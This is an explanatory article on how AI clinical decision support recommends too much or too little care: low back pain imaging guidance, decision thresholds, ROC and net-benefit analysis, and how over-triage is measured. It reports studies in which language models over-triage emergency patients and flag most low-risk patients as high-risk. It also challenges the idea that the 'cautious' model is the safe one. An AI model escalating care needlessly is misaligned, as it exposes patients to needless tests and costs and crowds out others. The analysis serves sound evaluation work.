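# Over-referral and over-imaging in AI clinical decision support, and the harms of recommending too much or too little

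## Referral and imaging decisions, and where language models enter them

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians or patients about diagnosis, tests, referral or treatment. Older products apply rules their makers wrote by hand. Many newer ones run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and accept questions in ordinary words about almost any complaint. Many of these questions are about whether a patient needs more care than staying at home or ordinary follow-up. Escalation means recommending more care, such as a visit, a test, a scan, a specialist or the emergency department. Over-referral and over-imaging occur when a doctor or a model escalates patients who stand to gain nothing from it. The opposite error leaves a sick patient without the scan or specialist that would have helped.

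A referral transfers part of a patient's care to a specialist, an imaging order is a request for a scan, and triage determines how soon someone must see the patient. Low back pain is a useful example of these decisions. According to *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Low Back Pain* (2021), it is the leading cause of years lived with disability in the United States, and the guidance on when to order imaging for it is unusually firm.

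### A patient with new back pain

Consider a 40-year-old woman who sees her family doctor three days after her lower back began to hurt. The pain runs down her left leg, a sign that a nerve root may be irritated (radiculopathy). She suspects a slipped disc and asks for a scan.

The doctor takes a history and examines her, looking for red flags, which are findings that make a serious cause more likely. *An Image-Based Review of the ACR Appropriateness Criteria for Low Back Pain* includes among them trauma, unexplained weight loss, fever or infection, a weakened immune system, and a minor fall or heavy lift in a patient who is elderly or may have osteoporosis. MedStar Family Choice (2024), a US health plan, also lists the signs of cauda equina syndrome, in which something compresses the bundle of nerves at the base of the spine. They include numbness where the body would touch a saddle, sudden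 trouble emptying or controlling the bladder, and worsening leg weakness. The syndrome is an emergency because delay can make the damage permanent.

If the doctor finds none of these, she can treat the pain and wait, arrange to examine the patient again, order an MRI, or refer the patient to a spine specialist.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body of US radiologists, publishes guidance on the imaging part of that choice, called the Appropriateness Criteria. Expert panels review the evidence and grade each imaging procedure for a described clinical situation as "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate". The table gives the grades for two common procedures from ACR's *Low Back Pain*.

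| Situation | MRI without contrast | Plain X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| New pain, no red flags, no treatment yet | Usually not appropriate | Usually not appropriate |
| Longer-lasting pain, no red flags, no treatment yet | Usually not appropriate | Usually not appropriate |
| Longer-lasting pain that persists or worsens during or after six weeks of treatment, in a candidate for surgery or another intervention | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate |
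| Suspected cauda equina syndrome | Usually appropriate | Usually not appropriate |
| Earlier back surgery, with new or worsening symptoms | Usually appropriate | Usually appropriate |
| Minor trauma, osteoporosis, old age or long-term steroid use | Usually appropriate | Usually appropriate |
| Suspected cancer or infection, or a weakened immune system | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate (panel disagreed) |

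The woman belongs in the first row, where the panel gave all eleven procedures it considered the lowest grade. Her leg pain does not change that. The second row is perhaps more surprising, because pain that has lasted for months still does not justify a scan if nobody has yet tried to treat it. A patient without red flags moves into the third row when treatment has failed and she is a candidate for surgery or another intervention, because a scan of her spine could then change her care.

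This is why waiting counts as an action. It is a fairly informative test. *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Low Back Pain* describes uncomplicated acute back pain as benign and self-limited, so if the woman is well again in three weeks, the doctor has learned most of what she needed to know without a scan. If the pain has not improved after six weeks of medication and physical therapy, the harmless explanations have become less likely, and an MRI can inform a decision. The same MRI on day three might well have shown a damaged disc without changing the treatment. *An Image-Based Review of the ACR Appropriateness Criteria for Low Back Pain* reproduces the scans of an 87-year-old man with back and leg pain, whose first MRI showed a large disc extrusion (disc material pushed out of place) that was gone on the follow-up scan. His case shows that an accurate early scan can be a poor guide to what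 a patient will need later, though one illustrative case cannot show how often this happens.

Waiting can also cause harm. An infection or a tumour may show no sign on day three, and waiting six weeks delays its treatment by that long. The doctor therefore tells the patient to come back at once if the numbness, bladder trouble or weakness appears, and otherwise to return for another examination on a set date. Without those instructions, nobody is monitoring the patient, and the wait provides much less information. The action threshold is how probable a serious cause has to be before acting is better than waiting.

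A language model usually receives a typed description of such a patient at a single point in this sequence. It cannot test her reflexes, and it has no information about how she fared unless someone types that in later. It can still recommend waiting, with the same conditions, but the patient or her doctor has to carry them out.

An MRI for this woman on day three would be low-value care, which is care whose expected harm and cost exceed its expected benefit for that patient. MRI involves no ionising radiation, so the harm is mostly indirect. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Imaging Appropriateness Criteria* lists unwarranted cost and incidental findings, which are unexpected abnormalities that lead to further tests just to show they are harmless. Because the definition depends on expected harm and benefit, the decision is judged on what the doctor knew when she made it, even if a needless scan happens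 to find an early tumour or a sensible decision to wait turns out badly.

If the woman had gone to an emergency department instead, a nurse would have triaged her first. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes triage in Hong Kong's public hospitals, where nurses sort patients into five categories with target times to treatment of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes. Moving her from category 4 to category 3 would cut her target from two hours to half an hour, and if the department were full, someone else would wait longer.

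Over-triage means assigning a case more urgency than the reference standard does, and under-triage means assigning it less. The reference standard is the judgement, guideline or outcome that evaluators choose to score against. Wong and Wong had experienced nurses agree on a category for each patient from the notes available at triage, and separately checked how ill the patients turned out to be. The choice of standard can change the result, because a nurse can follow the guideline correctly and still assign less urgency than the patient's illness turns out to warrant.

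### Who receives the advice, and who can correct it

Language models enter these decisions in three ways, and the main difference between them is who stands between a wrong answer and the patient.

In the first use, the woman's doctor might describe the case to a model and read its suggestion before choosing. This is the best protected of the three uses because the doctor has examined the patient and can ignore the answer. It has also grown very quickly. A study that JAMA published in October 2026 followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of about 270 million queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Diagnosis accounted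 for 13.9%, far less than treatment and management.

Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that three of the study's researchers work for OpenEvidence. The study measured use, not whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care. It found that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty, with emergency medicine the highest. Clinicians asking about an unfamiliar field are presumably less able to spot a needless or missing referral, so their ability to correct the answers may be weakest where people rely on it most.

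The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians. Its headline figure of 81% needs careful reading because it combines the 72% who had at least one AI use in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Much medical AI is used for paperwork, such as drafting discharge notes, which has little effect on who gets an MRI.

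In the second use, the patient asks the model, often before any clinician is involved. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. It also found that 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. In a second poll, in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. West Health (2026), working with the polling firm Gallup, surveyed more than 5,500 people in late 2025 and found that one in four adults used AI in this way. The questions and dates differ, but each result amounts to tens of millions of Americans using AI for health information or advice.

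Here a clinician is more likely to catch an unnecessary referral than a missed one. If a chatbot sends the woman with back pain to the emergency department unnecessarily, a nurse or doctor there will probably find that out. If it tells a man with early cauda equina syndrome to rest at home, no clinician knows about him, and he has to notice for himself that he is getting worse. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor, which leaves about four in ten who did not. Some of them surely didn't need to. But 19% of AI health users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using it, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. These people may find it hard to get a second opinion.

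The third use is automated routing or ordering, where the software's output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. England's National Health Service is preparing an AI tool in the NHS App that will direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tool will reach 200,000 people in its first year and that health leaders question the evidence behind it. *NHS Embraces Algorithmic Patient Routing* (Pkhakadze, 2026) gives April 2028 as the deployment date.

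Imaging orders could be automated in the same way. *Evidence Is All You Need* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model reads a one-line patient summary and picks the matching topic in the Appropriateness Criteria, and an ordinary program then looks up the recommended scan. The system was designed to assist clinicians, but the same two steps could place orders without one. In an automated system, the first person able to correct an error is whoever receives the patient, perhaps a pharmacist expecting someone with a muscle strain. The organisation that runs the system can also find errors by auditing its results, and it has good reason to, because one badly set rule applies to every similar patient.

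### Two profiles, and the trouble with "conservative"

A model has an escalating profile if it readily recommends escalation and a restrained profile if it seldom does. These terms describe how readily a model recommends escalation, not how well it tells sick patients from healthy ones, so a model with an escalating profile can still miss an emergency.

Wong and Wong's comparison includes a clear example of the first kind. They gave 236 real emergency cases to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, with instructions but no guideline or past cases to consult. It over-triaged 68 patients (28.8%) and under-triaged 4 (1.7%) relative to the nurses' consensus.

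These plain labels are needed because doctors and AI researchers use the usual ones in opposite senses. To a doctor, conservative management means doing less, with painkillers, physical therapy and time tried before surgery. The six weeks of treatment before an MRI are conservative in this sense, and a colleague who scanned everyone on day three would seem aggressive. AI researchers often use "conservative" or "cautious" for a model that sends more people to hospital, because they are thinking of the risk of missing something. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system flooded with "exaggerated cautious overtriaged patients". A hospital that bought a "conservative" model expecting fewer scans could end up with more. Both fields also use the word approvingly, which makes it easy to assume that the cautious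 option is the safe one before anybody has counted the harms on each side.

### The human baseline

Clinicians make both errors too, and any fair judgement of a model has to take that into account. For imaging, Yao and colleagues cite an ACR estimate that up to 50% of the scans performed in emergency departments each year are not clinically indicated. That figure is a ceiling, and it comes from the body that publishes the proposed remedy, the Appropriateness Criteria, which are meant to reduce over-imaging and now cover more than 200 topics. In interviews that Yao and colleagues also cite, fewer than 1% of physicians used the criteria as their first resource when ordering a scan. The text is dense and emergency doctors have little time to search it, which is much of the case for having a language model do the searching.

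Triage can also underestimate how urgently patients need care. Trauma systems, which decide which injured people go to a specialised centre, deliberately tolerate more over-triage to avoid deaths from under-triage. Gaber and colleagues give the usual targets as at most 35% over-triage and at most 5% under-triage. They also cite a review of human triage in the field that found over-triage of 12% to 31%, within the target, but under-triage of 14% to 34%, well above it. The nurses in Wong and Wong's hospital did better. Of 130 patients whose illness later proved serious, nurses had initially categorised 117 as high-risk and missed 13.

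Before language models, software that advised patients often recommended more care than they needed. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask a series of questions and then suggest a diagnosis or a level of care. In 2015 Hannah Semigran and colleagues published a test of 23 of them in the BMJ, using 45 standardised patient descriptions. The checkers gave appropriate advice on urgency in 80% of the emergencies but in only 33% of the cases where self-care would have been enough. Because self-care is the lowest level of care, the errors in that last group were all over-triage.

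## How a threshold turns a probability into a recommendation

A symptom checker that sends a man with a cold to a doctor may have overestimated his chance of serious illness. Or it may have estimated that chance correctly and recommended the visit anyway because its threshold is very low. The advice looks the same in both cases. Better medical knowledge would correct the estimate, but the right threshold depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary visit.

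### The action threshold

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed medicine's standard method for calculating a threshold. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, they described the basic version in 1975. They extended it to decisions about tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

In the basic version a doctor must either act or not act, with no further test available. The patient has the disease or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number that expresses how good it is. Two differences between these numbers matter, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define them in this way:

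- B, the net benefit, is how much better off a patient with the disease is if the doctor acts.
- H, the net harm, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if the doctor acts.

Let p be the probability that this patient has the disease. Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

The doctor should act when this is above zero. It equals zero when p × B = (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the action threshold:

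p* = H / (H + B)

Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* gives the example of a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected heart attack. Suppose the drug kills 1% of patients who are not having a heart attack, by causing bleeding in the brain, and lowers mortality by 3 percentage points in those who are. The threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. It would still be 25% if both figures were ten times smaller, because it depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

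Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary test or treatment. The odds at the threshold, p*/(1 − p*), equal H/B, where H is the harm of acting unnecessarily and B is the benefit of acting when the disease is present. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a missed spinal infection were 99 times as bad as a needless MRI, the threshold for scanning would be 1%.

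The same formula covers scans and referrals. Because a scan does not treat the disease, B depends on whether the scan would show it and whether finding it would improve the patient's care. For a slipped disc in the woman with new back pain, B is close to zero, so an early MRI is not justified even if she almost certainly has one.

A guideline group at NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, agreed that a 3% risk of cancer warrants an urgent referral or an investigation such as a brain scan or endoscopy, with certain exceptions. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had corresponded to a risk below 5%. Referring people at a 5% risk means accepting 19 referrals of people without cancer for each cancer found, and referring at 3% means accepting about 32.

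The threshold depends heavily on what H includes. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* calculates treatment thresholds for rural Burkina Faso. The threshold was 0.3% for children and 7.1% for adults when only deaths from the disease and the treatment were counted. Adding costs raised the adult threshold to 52.5%, even at the higher of the money values assigned to preventing a death. A doctor would therefore treat an adult with a 10% chance of malaria under the first calculation but not the second.

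Doctors' own thresholds often differ from the calculated ones. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. Calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. Thresholds calculated from the physicians' own estimates of the separate risks were much the same as those calculated from published figures, so the gap seems to arise when people combine the risks in their heads. Regret may explain part of the gap, since clinicians appear to count a death they cause as worse than one they fail to prevent. In one of these studies, from Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the physicians' intuitive threshold of 52.5%. The formula doesn't determine whether H should include regret, which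 depends partly on who should set H and B.

### Two thresholds around a test

Usually the doctor can also test before deciding, but tests are sometimes wrong. A test's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and its false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease who test positive.

Below p*, a doctor with no test would not treat. A test changes that only for patients who test positive. It brings treatment to some sick patients, a gain of p × sensitivity × B, and to some healthy ones, a loss of (1 − p) × false-positive rate × H. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the testing threshold:

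(false-positive rate × H) / (false-positive rate × H + sensitivity × B)

Above p*, the doctor would treat without a test, so a test matters only for patients who test negative. It spares healthy patients the treatment but also withholds it from the sick patients whom it misses. The same reasoning gives the test-treatment threshold:

((1 − false-positive rate) × H) / ((1 − false-positive rate) × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

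With Mandell's figures of H = 1 and B = 3, a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 has a testing threshold of 4% and a test-treatment threshold of 60%. Under Pauker and Kassirer's rule, the clinician neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below 4%, treats without testing if it is above 60%, and otherwise tests and follows the result.

The test may also cost money or hurt the patient. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) includes these costs and harms in both formulas, which narrows the range at both ends. If the imaginary test killed one patient in a thousand, it would be worth doing only when the probability of disease was between 8% and 53%.

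Testing a patient whose probability of disease is outside the range is wasteful because no result would change what the doctor does. National Academies Press describes a patient with a 90% chance of heart disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98% and a normal one lowers it only to 76%, a difference many physicians would consider too small to justify the test. For CT scans of the coronary arteries, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* puts the useful range between 7% and 67%. Within that range, a positive scan raises the probability of disease above 50%, where guidance recommends further heart testing, and a negative one lowers it below 15%, where doctors should consider other causes of the chest pain.

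The range also depends on the patient's condition. In one study that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, clinicians answered questions about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, their answers implied testing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above 23% they would treat at once. A language model can therefore over-test on either side of this range, by recommending a scan for someone who is very unlikely to be ill or for someone so likely to be ill that the scan only delays treatment.

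### Discrimination and the ROC curve

Many tests and risk models produce a number, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a result counts as positive. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) described how to choose it, depending on whether the physician is concerned with harm to health, financial costs or information. Lowering the cutoff catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones.

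The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible cutoff. At the bottom left corner the cutoff flags nobody, and at the top right it flags everybody. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them. The area under the curve (AUC) is the usual measure of discrimination, the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

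The AUC describes the whole curve, but a recommendation comes from one point on it. *Label leakage unmasked* calculates the best cutoff for a conventional machine-learning model that screens for autism, given different weights for missed cases and unnecessary referrals. When the two errors counted equally, the best cutoff was 0.48 and the model caught 50% of cases. When a missed case counted five times as much, the cutoff fell to 0.14 and the model caught 99.8%, although its ability to rank patients had not changed. Those cutoffs are close to the 0.50 and 0.17 that H/(H + B) predicts.

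A language model that answers only "refer" or "wait" also has a default operating point, even if nobody chose it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four older models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. The researchers could recover a risk ranking from each model's internal activations with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, but the models' answers differed more.

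| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.51 |

All four leaned towards "high", and each flagged more than half of the women who did not have the disease. These results suggest that models with much the same information about risk can have quite different defaults. They do not prove that the four points lie on one curve, because the AUC came from the activations and the error rates came from the answers. The same study also tested whether a model moves its point when someone states how harmful each kind of error is.

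The best point on a curve follows from the earlier formula. Flagging more patients adds p × B for each unit of extra sensitivity and costs (1 − p) × H for each unit of extra false positives, where p is now the prevalence, the share of all patients who have the disease. It is worth moving up the curve as long as the curve is steeper than

(H/B) × (1 − p)/p

and the best point is where its slope equals this value. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*, which credits the rule to Metz, uses it to choose cutoffs for measurements of liver stiffness. ROC curves are steep at the bottom left and flatten towards the top right. A rare disease or a harmful action makes the required slope steep, so the best point flags few patients. A common disease or a serious miss makes it shallow, and the best point flags many.

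### Two systems in two settings

Two hypothetical systems that recommend scans can distinguish sick from healthy patients equally well but use different thresholds. System A escalates more readily, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.40. System B is more restrained, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. If the risk scores of sick and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width, with means about 2.3 standard deviations apart, both systems lie on the same ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.95.

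The table shows their results for 1,000 patients in a setting where 1% have the disease, such as a general practice, and in one where 20% do, such as a specialist clinic. An unnecessary scan here means a scan of a patient without the disease.

| Prevalence | System | Cases found | Cases missed | Unnecessary scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 cases) | A | 9.8 | 0.2 | 396 |
| 1% (10 cases) | B | 8.5 | 1.5 | 99 |
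| 20% (200 cases) | A | 196 | 4 | 320 |
| 20% (200 cases) | B | 170 | 30 | 80 |

At 1% prevalence, A finds 1.3 more cases than B, with 297 more unnecessary scans, or about 228 per extra case. At 20%, it finds 26 more cases with 240 more unnecessary scans, or about 9 per extra case. The ratio falls, though neither system has changed, because there are more cases for A to find through its higher sensitivity and fewer healthy people for it to flag.

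Suppose finding one case is worth about 32 unnecessary scans, the rate implied by a 3% threshold. B is then the better system in the general practice, and A is better in the clinic. A hospital that tested both systems with its specialists would choose A, and if it then gave A to its family doctors, they would have the worse system for their patients.

Prevalence also changes the trade-off that a fixed setting implies. If the bell-curve assumption holds, B's setting is best in the general practice when finding a case is worth about 74 unnecessary scans, but in the clinic when it is worth only about 3. A default setting tuned carefully in one place can therefore be far off in another.

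Researchers often avoid the question by choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. B has the higher index in both settings, 0.75 to 0.58. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the index contains a hidden cost ratio that depends on prevalence. The cutoff it selects is right only if a found case is worth 99 unnecessary scans at 1% prevalence and 4 at 20%. Few doctors would weigh a missed case so differently in two clinics just because prevalence differed.

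### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts both errors on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as

sensitivity × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

where w is the odds at the action threshold, which is H/B again. The idea is older than its medical use. Böttcher and Felder trace it to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 used the same calculation to value tornado forecasts.

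Net benefit is measured in cases found, so a net benefit of 5 per 1,000 patients is equivalent to finding five cases with no unnecessary scans. At a 3% threshold, the weight w on each unnecessary scan is 3/97, or about 0.031. In the general practice, B's net benefit is 8.5 − 99 × 0.031, or about 5.4, and A's is 9.8 − 396 × 0.031, or about −2.4.

The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients at three thresholds. Scanning nobody always scores zero.

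| Prevalence | Action threshold | A | B | Scan everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.8 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 3% | −2.4 | 5.4 | −20.6 |
| 1% | 10% | −34.2 | −2.5 | −100.0 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 194.4 | 169.6 | 196.0 |
| 20% | 3% | 186.1 | 167.5 | 175.3 |
| 20% | 10% | 160.4 | 161.1 | 111.1 |

At a 3% threshold in the general practice, using A is worse than scanning nobody, even though A misses almost no one and ranks patients very well. In the clinic at the same threshold, using B is worse than scanning everyone. Vickers and colleagues compare every system with these two policies because a system with an excellent AUC can still do more harm than having no system.

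A decision curve plots each strategy's net benefit against the threshold. In the general practice, B has the highest net benefit at thresholds from about 0.4% to 8%, and above that scanning nobody is best. In the clinic, A has the highest net benefit from about 0.8% to 10%, and B has the highest from about 10% to 68%. The curves assume each system gives a fixed yes-or-no answer. A system that reported a probability could use a different cutoff at each threshold, so it could serve both settings.

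Where clinics normally scan everyone, counting the scans avoided can be easier. A avoids 480 unnecessary scans in the clinic but misses 4 cases. At a 3% threshold, those misses offset about 129 of the avoided scans, so the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 351 scans without missing a case.

Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose the threshold. People must first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harms of each error, and then check which strategy does best within it. Their guide also gives an example of poor calibration, where predicted risks don't match how often the disease occurs. If someone divided every risk estimate from a prostate cancer model by ten, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy. Poor calibration can therefore make a system recommend too little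 even when its threshold is sensible.

Many evaluations measure only discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reviews machine-learning models for cardiac surgery and finds that decision curves are still rarely used. In a large comparison that used them, the gain over the established risk score was modest.

### What the threshold formula leaves out

Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi note in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 model assumes a single illness with a well-defined, effective treatment. A person who types symptoms into a chatbot could have any of several illnesses. Suppose the threshold for an MRI is 1% and a patient has a 0.5% chance of each of three serious causes, all equally harmful to miss. No single cause is likely enough to justify the scan, but their combined probability of about 1.5% is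 above the threshold.

The formula also treats scans as unlimited. Suppose the clinic can perform only 250 scans for its 1,000 patients. B flags 250 people, 170 of whom have the disease. A flags 516, and if the clinic scans them in order of arrival until the slots run out, it finds about 95 cases. B now does better than A, reversing the earlier ranking, although A could make up the loss if it also listed its patients by risk. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) provides formulas that account for such limits. In its case studies of admission to intensive care, a limit such as three free beds reduced the net benefit and changed the best way to allocate beds.

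H normally counts only harm to the patient being seen, but in a full clinic an unnecessary scan also harms whoever would have had the slot. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* argues that using a scarce resource displaces more health elsewhere than its price suggests, and counting that loss would raise the threshold. Treating one person's tuberculosis also protects the people around them, which increases B and lowers the threshold.

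The formula also leaves out time. It compares acting now with not acting, but the woman with back pain can still have her MRI in six weeks. The benefit term, B, should therefore be the benefit of scanning her now instead of later, which is usually smaller. Errors also accumulate over repeated decisions. If a healthy patient consulted system B five times and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary scan would be 41%. With system A it would be 92%. Real errors probably recur in the same patients, so these figures are likely too high, but repeated imaging is common. *D-Dimer Use and Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis in Emergency Units* cites US reports in which a third of patients evaluated for a clot in the lungs had undergone repeated CT scans to look for one.

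Patients also value the outcomes differently. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the usual weight has twice the threshold. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* asked people whether they would want a test for cancer at various levels of risk. Of these people, 87% said yes at a 1% risk and 89% at a 10% risk. Most therefore have a personal threshold of 1% or lower, well under NICE's 3%, although NICE also had to count the cost of referring more people. Responses also varied by test. At a 1% risk, 92% would have had a chest X-ray for lung cancer but only 81% would have had a colonoscopy for bowel cancer, and 11% would have refused the colonoscopy even at a 10% risk.

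## How over-recommendation and under-recommendation are measured

The sensitivity and false-positive rate given for systems A and B in the last section assume that we already know which patients needed the scan. To test a real model, evaluators must first choose a reference standard to determine this. There are four common choices, and the same model can seem prone to escalate when judged by one and restrained when judged by another.

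### Four reference standards

The easiest standard to obtain is what the treating doctor did, because hospital records already contain it, but it treats the doctor's habits as correct. Suppose doctors scan 40 of 100 patients with back pain and only 20 of those scans are indicated, the proportion in ACR's upper estimate for emergency departments. A model that recommends exactly the 20 indicated scans is right about all 100 patients. Its sensitivity measured against the doctors' orders is only 50%, so it seems to miss half the patients who need a scan. A model that copied all 40 orders, including the 20 needless ones, would score 100%. When doctors miss cases, a correct model can instead seem to recommend too much. If a doctor sends home a patient with a spinal infection without ordering an MRI, a model's correct recommendation of one counts as a false positive.

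A guideline such as the Appropriateness Criteria removes local habits from the comparison, and evaluators who used it would count the 20 extra scans as errors. But a guideline also has a threshold, and evaluators who rely on it cannot detect whether that threshold is too high or too low. Referring a patient with a 4% risk of cancer is over-referral under a 5% threshold but correct under NICE's 3%. Evaluators must also leave out patients who fit none of the situations the guideline describes, or force them into the nearest one, and these may well be the patients for whom judgement matters most.

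A panel of clinicians can judge any case. Wong and Wong's nurses did not see the original category. Two labelled each patient independently, and a third settled disagreements. This corrects for one clinician's habits, but not for a bias the whole panel shares. Panel members also read notes instead of examining patients. This makes the comparison with a model fair, but both the panel and the model may miss what an examination would have shown.

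Some "expert" labels begin as a model's answers. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label messages patients had sent to an online doctor service. Two researchers then reviewed 300 of the labels and changed 114. After their corrections, 48% of those messages were labeled self-care and 9% emergencies. Among 700 other messages from the same pool, which kept Claude's labels, the shares were 29% and 13%. The difference suggests that without the review, the model's tendency to escalate would have become part of the reference standard.

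The last option is the patient's later outcome, which Wong and Wong could check for 226 of their 236 patients. Outcomes can show that clinicians were wrong, which the other standards cannot do reliably. But if nobody scans a patient, his tumour may never enter the records, so the miss goes uncounted. Early treatment can also prevent the bad outcome, which makes a correct escalation look unnecessary. Finally, judging by outcomes counts sensible decisions that turned out badly as errors. That bad luck should roughly average out in a large sample, but the other two problems remain.

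### Rates, directed errors and weights

For a yes-or-no decision, two rates are enough. The false-positive rate measures over-recommendation, and the share of needed actions that the model fails to recommend (one minus sensitivity) measures under-recommendation. Many studies use other names for these rates. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which scored models against the majority vote of three physicians, calls unnecessary escalation "overburden" and uses "harm" mainly for necessary care that goes unrecommended. However, a needless scan can harm a patient as well as burden a clinic.

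A rate of over-recommendation is hard to interpret without knowing which cases are in its denominator. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether a model answering a patient correctly chooses between asking for more information, advising self-care, recommending ordinary care and recommending urgent care. It counts "unnecessary care" whenever the model recommends professional care and the reference answer is to ask for more information or advise self-care. In 74 of the 123 test points where this error is possible, the reference answer is to ask for more information. Much of the measured "unnecessary care" may therefore be premature advice to patients who would have needed a visit anyway.

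On a scale with several levels, evaluators can report the over-triage and under-triage rates for each level. They can also calculate a directed error, which is the predicted level minus the reference level. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage scale that many hospitals use, runs from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. Putting a level 3 patient in level 2 is a directed error of −1, so a negative average means the model leans towards over-triage. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, an average near zero can come from a model that is nearly always right or from one that is often wrong in both directions.

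Counting orders requires no reference standard. For every 1,000 patients in the general practice from the last section, system A orders about 406 scans and system B about 108. Weighting orders by price makes an MRI count for more than a blood test. These totals make it easy to compare models with each other or with doctors, but they don't show which orders the patients needed.

Some studies weight both errors and combine them into one score. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, uses different weights for different health systems. Where hospitals have room for more referrals, the penalty for treating an emergency locally is 50 points. Where hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for immediately referring someone the local clinic could have treated is 8 points, and missed emergencies carry a moderate penalty. A model's rank can therefore change with the setting,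 as it did for systems A and B.

A set of measures that leaves out a type of error gives that error a weight of zero. Zhou and Li measure safety by the share of urgent and emergency cases that a model recognises and by its rates of under-triage and severe under-triage. A model could send every self-care patient to a doctor without scoring worse on any of these. The error would show up in their main accuracy measure, but a reader who looked only at the safety figures would miss it.

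### Why accuracy and kappa conceal direction

Most studies lead with accuracy or kappa. Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is the agreement expected if the model and the reference each assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. Triage studies often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance in levels, so a two-level error counts four times as much as a one-level error.

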